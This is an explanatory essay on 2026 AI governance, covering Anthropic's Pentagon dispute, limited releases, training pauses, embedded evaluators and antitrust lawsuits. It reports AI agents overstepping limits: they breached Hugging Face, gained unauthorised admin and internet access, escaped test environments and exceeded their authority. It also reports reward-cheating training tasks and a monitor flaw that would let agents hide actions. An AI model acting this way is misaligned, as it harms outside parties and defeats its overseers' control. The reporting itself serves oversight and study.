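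The full D.C. Circuit may well agree to rehear Anthropic's case. Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the president's side (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Michael was still defending the designation on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic doesn't allow its software to be used for weapons development. RedState reports that the company did allow this, so the two sides seem to disagree even about what the restrictions are.

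### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's competitors did not join its refusal. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations filed another.

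The Pentagon needed Claude, but only temporarily. It gave itself six months to find a replacement and, according to Freedom Bunker, used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic could refuse the new terms on its own, but it had no way to check whether the military was complying with the terms already in place.

It is less clear whether the company withstood the government. It kept both restrictions and still completed a record share sale. But it had told Lin's court that, without her protection, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could resist one part of the state partly because another part, the court, protected it. It also could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes.

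For that reason, the refusal probably did little by itself to reduce the danger from autonomous weapons. The danger is about the same if the replacement models are as reliable as Claude, and greater if they are less reliable. An unreliable model could misread a radar signal and start a fight that neither side wanted. But a restriction could also leave a country slower to defend itself than an enemy without one.

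Surveillance could do a different kind of harm. In a January essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A regime that used AI to watch everyone might be impossible to remove, which would make it an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's broad sense even if nobody died. One supplier's refusal to help prevents this only if other suppliers also refuse or the law forbids it.

The government's response may have a larger effect than the refusal itself. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials who served under both parties argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. If developers respond by writing weaker safeguards, the dispute will have raised the risk. It could also lower the risk by pushing Congress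 to act. Kris suggests that a government that rejects limits set by private contract may need stronger limits in public law. Outsiders may not find out which effect is greater, because much of what the military does with these models is secret.

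## Limited releases, pauses and agreements among AI developers

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon was about what one customer could do with its models, but developers also have to decide who should have access to a model and whether to keep building it. In 2026 the leading developers kept some models from the public, interrupted their own training and talked about slowing down together.

### Limited release

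OpenAI set the precedent for limited releases in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had built and published their own copy, which illustrates that withholding a model gains time only until someone else can make the same thing.

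In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the two levels of access the company now offers. The public gets models such as Fable 5 with classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited work such as writing malware. Evaluators and some early partners get models with weaker safeguards, to measure what the models can do or to defend computer systems. One of these models, Mythos 5, runs without cyber safeguards.

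OpenAI has restricted models similarly. When GPT-5.6 first appeared in mid-2026, only partners approved by the US government could use it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. In September the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

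Such restrictions are meant to give defenders a head start, and an episode at OpenAI suggests how they could use it. While testing the company's own defences, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. An attacker could have exploited the flaw to run code on other people's systems. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who issued corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The developers had already repaired the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they hadn't released the repair to users.

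The value of a head start depends on how quickly repairs reach users. If organisations fixed 5% of their remaining flaws each week, 54% would still be open after 12 weeks (0.95¹²) and 26% after 26 weeks (0.95²⁶). A delay of a few months would help a well-run bank much more than a hospital with old computers.

Limited release also lets a developer choose who can use a model to defend themselves. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) sees a "maximalist" vision at Anthropic, in which only the company and the US government decide who can use the most powerful AI. That is a reasonable worry for a small country whose hospitals and power companies are not among the chosen partners. But giving everyone access at once would also help attackers, who could exploit flaws before defenders install repairs.

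Restricting customers does nothing about what a model might do while its developer is still testing it.

### The breach of Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the agents also copied some of Hugging Face's private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later restrained the danger it had created, and has called the incident a potential "warning shot".

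OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had accessed real computer systems without permission. That is about one run in 23,500, but developers run such tests many thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

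Both companies then stopped some of their work. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. The table lists the main interruptions of 2026, including an earlier one at Anthropic.

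| Date | Company | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Training tasks that rewarded cheating or had other faults | Changes to the tasks used in RL | About a month | Only Anthropic, as far as it has said |
| August | Anthropic | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks for the RL tasks | METR was to review the incidents, not the pause |
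| August | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capability | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks | Only OpenAI, as far as it has said |
| August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Only OpenAI, as far as it has said |
| September | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | RL and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Only OpenAI, as far as it has said |
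| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | Its planned public release | Not in the line-up on 26 October | Anyone could see it wasn't on sale, but not whether staff used it |

Most of this work has resumed. By 31 August Anthropic was running cyber tests again and had restarted most of its RL, though some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*, and ended its September pause on 1 October. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release planned for October. When Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's frontier models on 26 October, the line-up included two other GPT-6.1 models but still had the older GPT-6 Astra at the top.

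The pauses were narrower than headlines suggested. OpenAI said its August measure was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. The company began rolling out Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing the pause.

They were still expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that its new monitoring, which checks what agents do and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and stopped work on most new features.

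Anthropic provides the best evidence that stopping can be useful. During its April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks and reinstated them only after repairing them. To test what happens without such repairs, it later trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

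This suggests that a month spent repairing training tasks can make a model less dangerous. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and it admits that faults remained after its repairs and may have contributed to the real incidents.

OpenAI's second pause shows how hard it is for a company to judge when to restart. OpenAI had spent August strengthening its research systems, but about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, another model got onto the internet. This time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents could escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to do these things without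 its monitors detecting them. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it concludes it cannot sufficiently protect. The company decides when the danger is unacceptable and when it has passed.

### Calls to slow down together

Developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members jointly fund research and share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but they have no agreement on how fast to develop the models.

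In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the effort they proposed would restrain their own employers as well as other developers.

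Dario Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, developers would coordinate their pace, and countries would then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

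Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He didn't specify a pace or a date.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

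An agreement among developers to slow AI development could violate the Sherman Act because customers would get less than competition would have given them. A subscriber might pay the same price next year for a worse model than they would have had without the agreement.

Wanting to protect the public is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work. The Court answered that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for slowing down AI together is uncomfortably similar, because it rests on the claim that competition makes developers cut corners.

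Companies have more freedom to ask for regulation, even jointly, because American law protects their right to petition the government. They can also adopt the same precautions without agreeing to do so.

The lawsuit that followed Amodei's essay depends on these distinctions. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on 18 September in federal court in California, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies' coordination began to take shape with the July letter and largely took place on the day of the essay. The Associated Press reports that they object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules or an antitrust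 exemption.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that an agreement exists. Courts can infer one from how companies behave, and public statements of support from three rivals within a day seem to support that inference. But companies can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing with each other to do it. OpenAI restarted its frontier training less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, which suggests it was not following such an agreement.

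The four companies had not responded to the allegations when the Associated Press reported them. Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right, because a company can let in outside evaluators on its own, but an agreement among companies to limit their speed is much harder to defend in court.

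### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The developers' own tests had missed important dangers. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment in its models as severe as the incidents revealed. Outside evaluators may notice problems that a company's staff overlook or would prefer not to find, if the company lets them investigate and publish.

Earlier arrangements gave outside evaluators limited freedom to publish their findings. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

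A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August went further. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the company could remove sensitive information from it. The researchers couldn't disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

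The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults within three weeks. It also shows the risk of relying on a company's description of its own monitoring.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. Accenture might still do honest work, but it could lose its joint business as well as its fee if it upset Anthropic.

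Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is much stronger. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, and encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can't block publication and can ask METR to leave out only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

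Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish the results.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of inspectors and decades of established procedure. He warns in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. The American nuclear industry's own inspectorate sends about 20 people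 to examine a single site. METR's team will probably find real problems, but if it reports nothing about some part of Anthropic's work, that may only mean nobody had time to look.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and their terms are narrower:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
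- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms show how publication rules affect what readers learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't ask it to remove a conclusion just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that information was missing but not what it was.

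Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised in September. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so they know what an evaluator needs to see.

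The companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about access, since an evaluator who moves from one developer to another could carry secrets. But Anthropic faces the same danger and gave METR much broader access. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could also reveal whether a rival is secretly racing ahead, but METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI don't include comparing how fast the companies are moving.

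### The White House Accord and stricter alternatives

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its promise of outside auditing has led to some action, as OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping it. But a company that chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor can see can keep this promise while avoiding unfavourable findings.

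The accord also doesn't commit the companies to slow down. It is closer to Amodei's first step than to his second, perhaps because Trump had rejected a slowdown weeks earlier.

The Frontier Act, a bill described in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Larger developers would also have to follow a published safety framework, pass an annual independent audit and publish a quarterly assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The assessment requirement would have applied directly to the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released them.

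The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would also let the authorities restrict a model that poses a foreseeable and immediate threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below most definitions of a catastrophe, which is sensible for a power meant to prevent one. A government order would bind even the developers that prefer to race, and developers would not need to make an agreement that breaks antitrust law.

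### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November four nonprofit groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого ИИ*, a report in the Russian trade publication Sostav, they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or releasing models more advanced than their current best, and from using AI to create better models autonomously. Existing products could apparently stay on sale.

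The claim relies on California's law against unfair competition. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. The plaintiffs say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's highest court accepted that kind of harm in a 2023 case, so the plaintiffs may at least be found entitled to sue.

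It is much less certain that a judge would freeze a whole industry's research. The known incidents are fairly limited, and the catastrophe the plaintiffs most want to prevent is a prediction. A judge could leave such a far-reaching choice to Congress, or order something smaller, such as better isolation of models during tests.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that its insurance may not cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. This warning illustrates the judgment-proof problem and supports the argument for preventing damage instead of relying on compensation afterwards. But if frank warnings become evidence against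 the companies that give them, lawyers will advise executives to say less, and the public could lose one of its few sources of information. None of the five companies had answered the claims when the suit was first reported.

A company could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by stopping development by itself, even though the two lawsuits seem to demand opposite things. The subscribers oppose only a private agreement between rivals. A court order that stopped all five defendants at once would remove their fear of losing ground to one another without requiring them to agree on anything, but developers such as DeepSeek would remain free to continue.

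### Whether competition defeats voluntary restraint

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it thought such promises don't work unless competitors make them too. Later events don't support the strongest version of that view. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped valuable work without any assurance that the other would do the same, and OpenAI gave up a planned release of its best model.

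But these were favourable conditions for restraint. The agents had broken into some of OpenAI's own systems, so the company was partly protecting itself. In August both companies had interrupted some of their training, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. The stops were also short. OpenAI's two pauses in RL lasted 25 days in total. No leading developer has held back for many months, mainly to protect people outside the company, while its rivals kept going. GPT-6.1 Astra could become the first such case if OpenAI keeps it off the market for long enough, but OpenAI might also have a commercial reason to withhold it, since customers might reject a model that exceeds its authority.

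Competition probably doesn't keep a company from pausing briefly after an embarrassing failure. It is more likely to affect when the company resumes and how much evidence of safety it requires first. Outsiders can see very little of either decision.

Many people reject a slowdown altogether. Trump, who dismisses the danger to humanity, wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, takes the milder position that a company should pause an unsafe product until it knows how to control it, which makes each company responsible for its own products.

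Chinese state media distrust the proposal for another reason. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei also wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. *China Daily* compared his plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Beijing seems to have little reason to join an arrangement designed partly to keep China behind. Without China, American officials will keep citing Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

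That reason is strongest for dangers that a rival would create anyway, such as a widely available model that helps people design weapons. It is weaker for accidents in a company's own laboratory. A Chinese developer's progress wouldn't have made the attack on Hugging Face less harmful, and OpenAI could have prevented it by isolating its agents properly, though this would have caused some delay.
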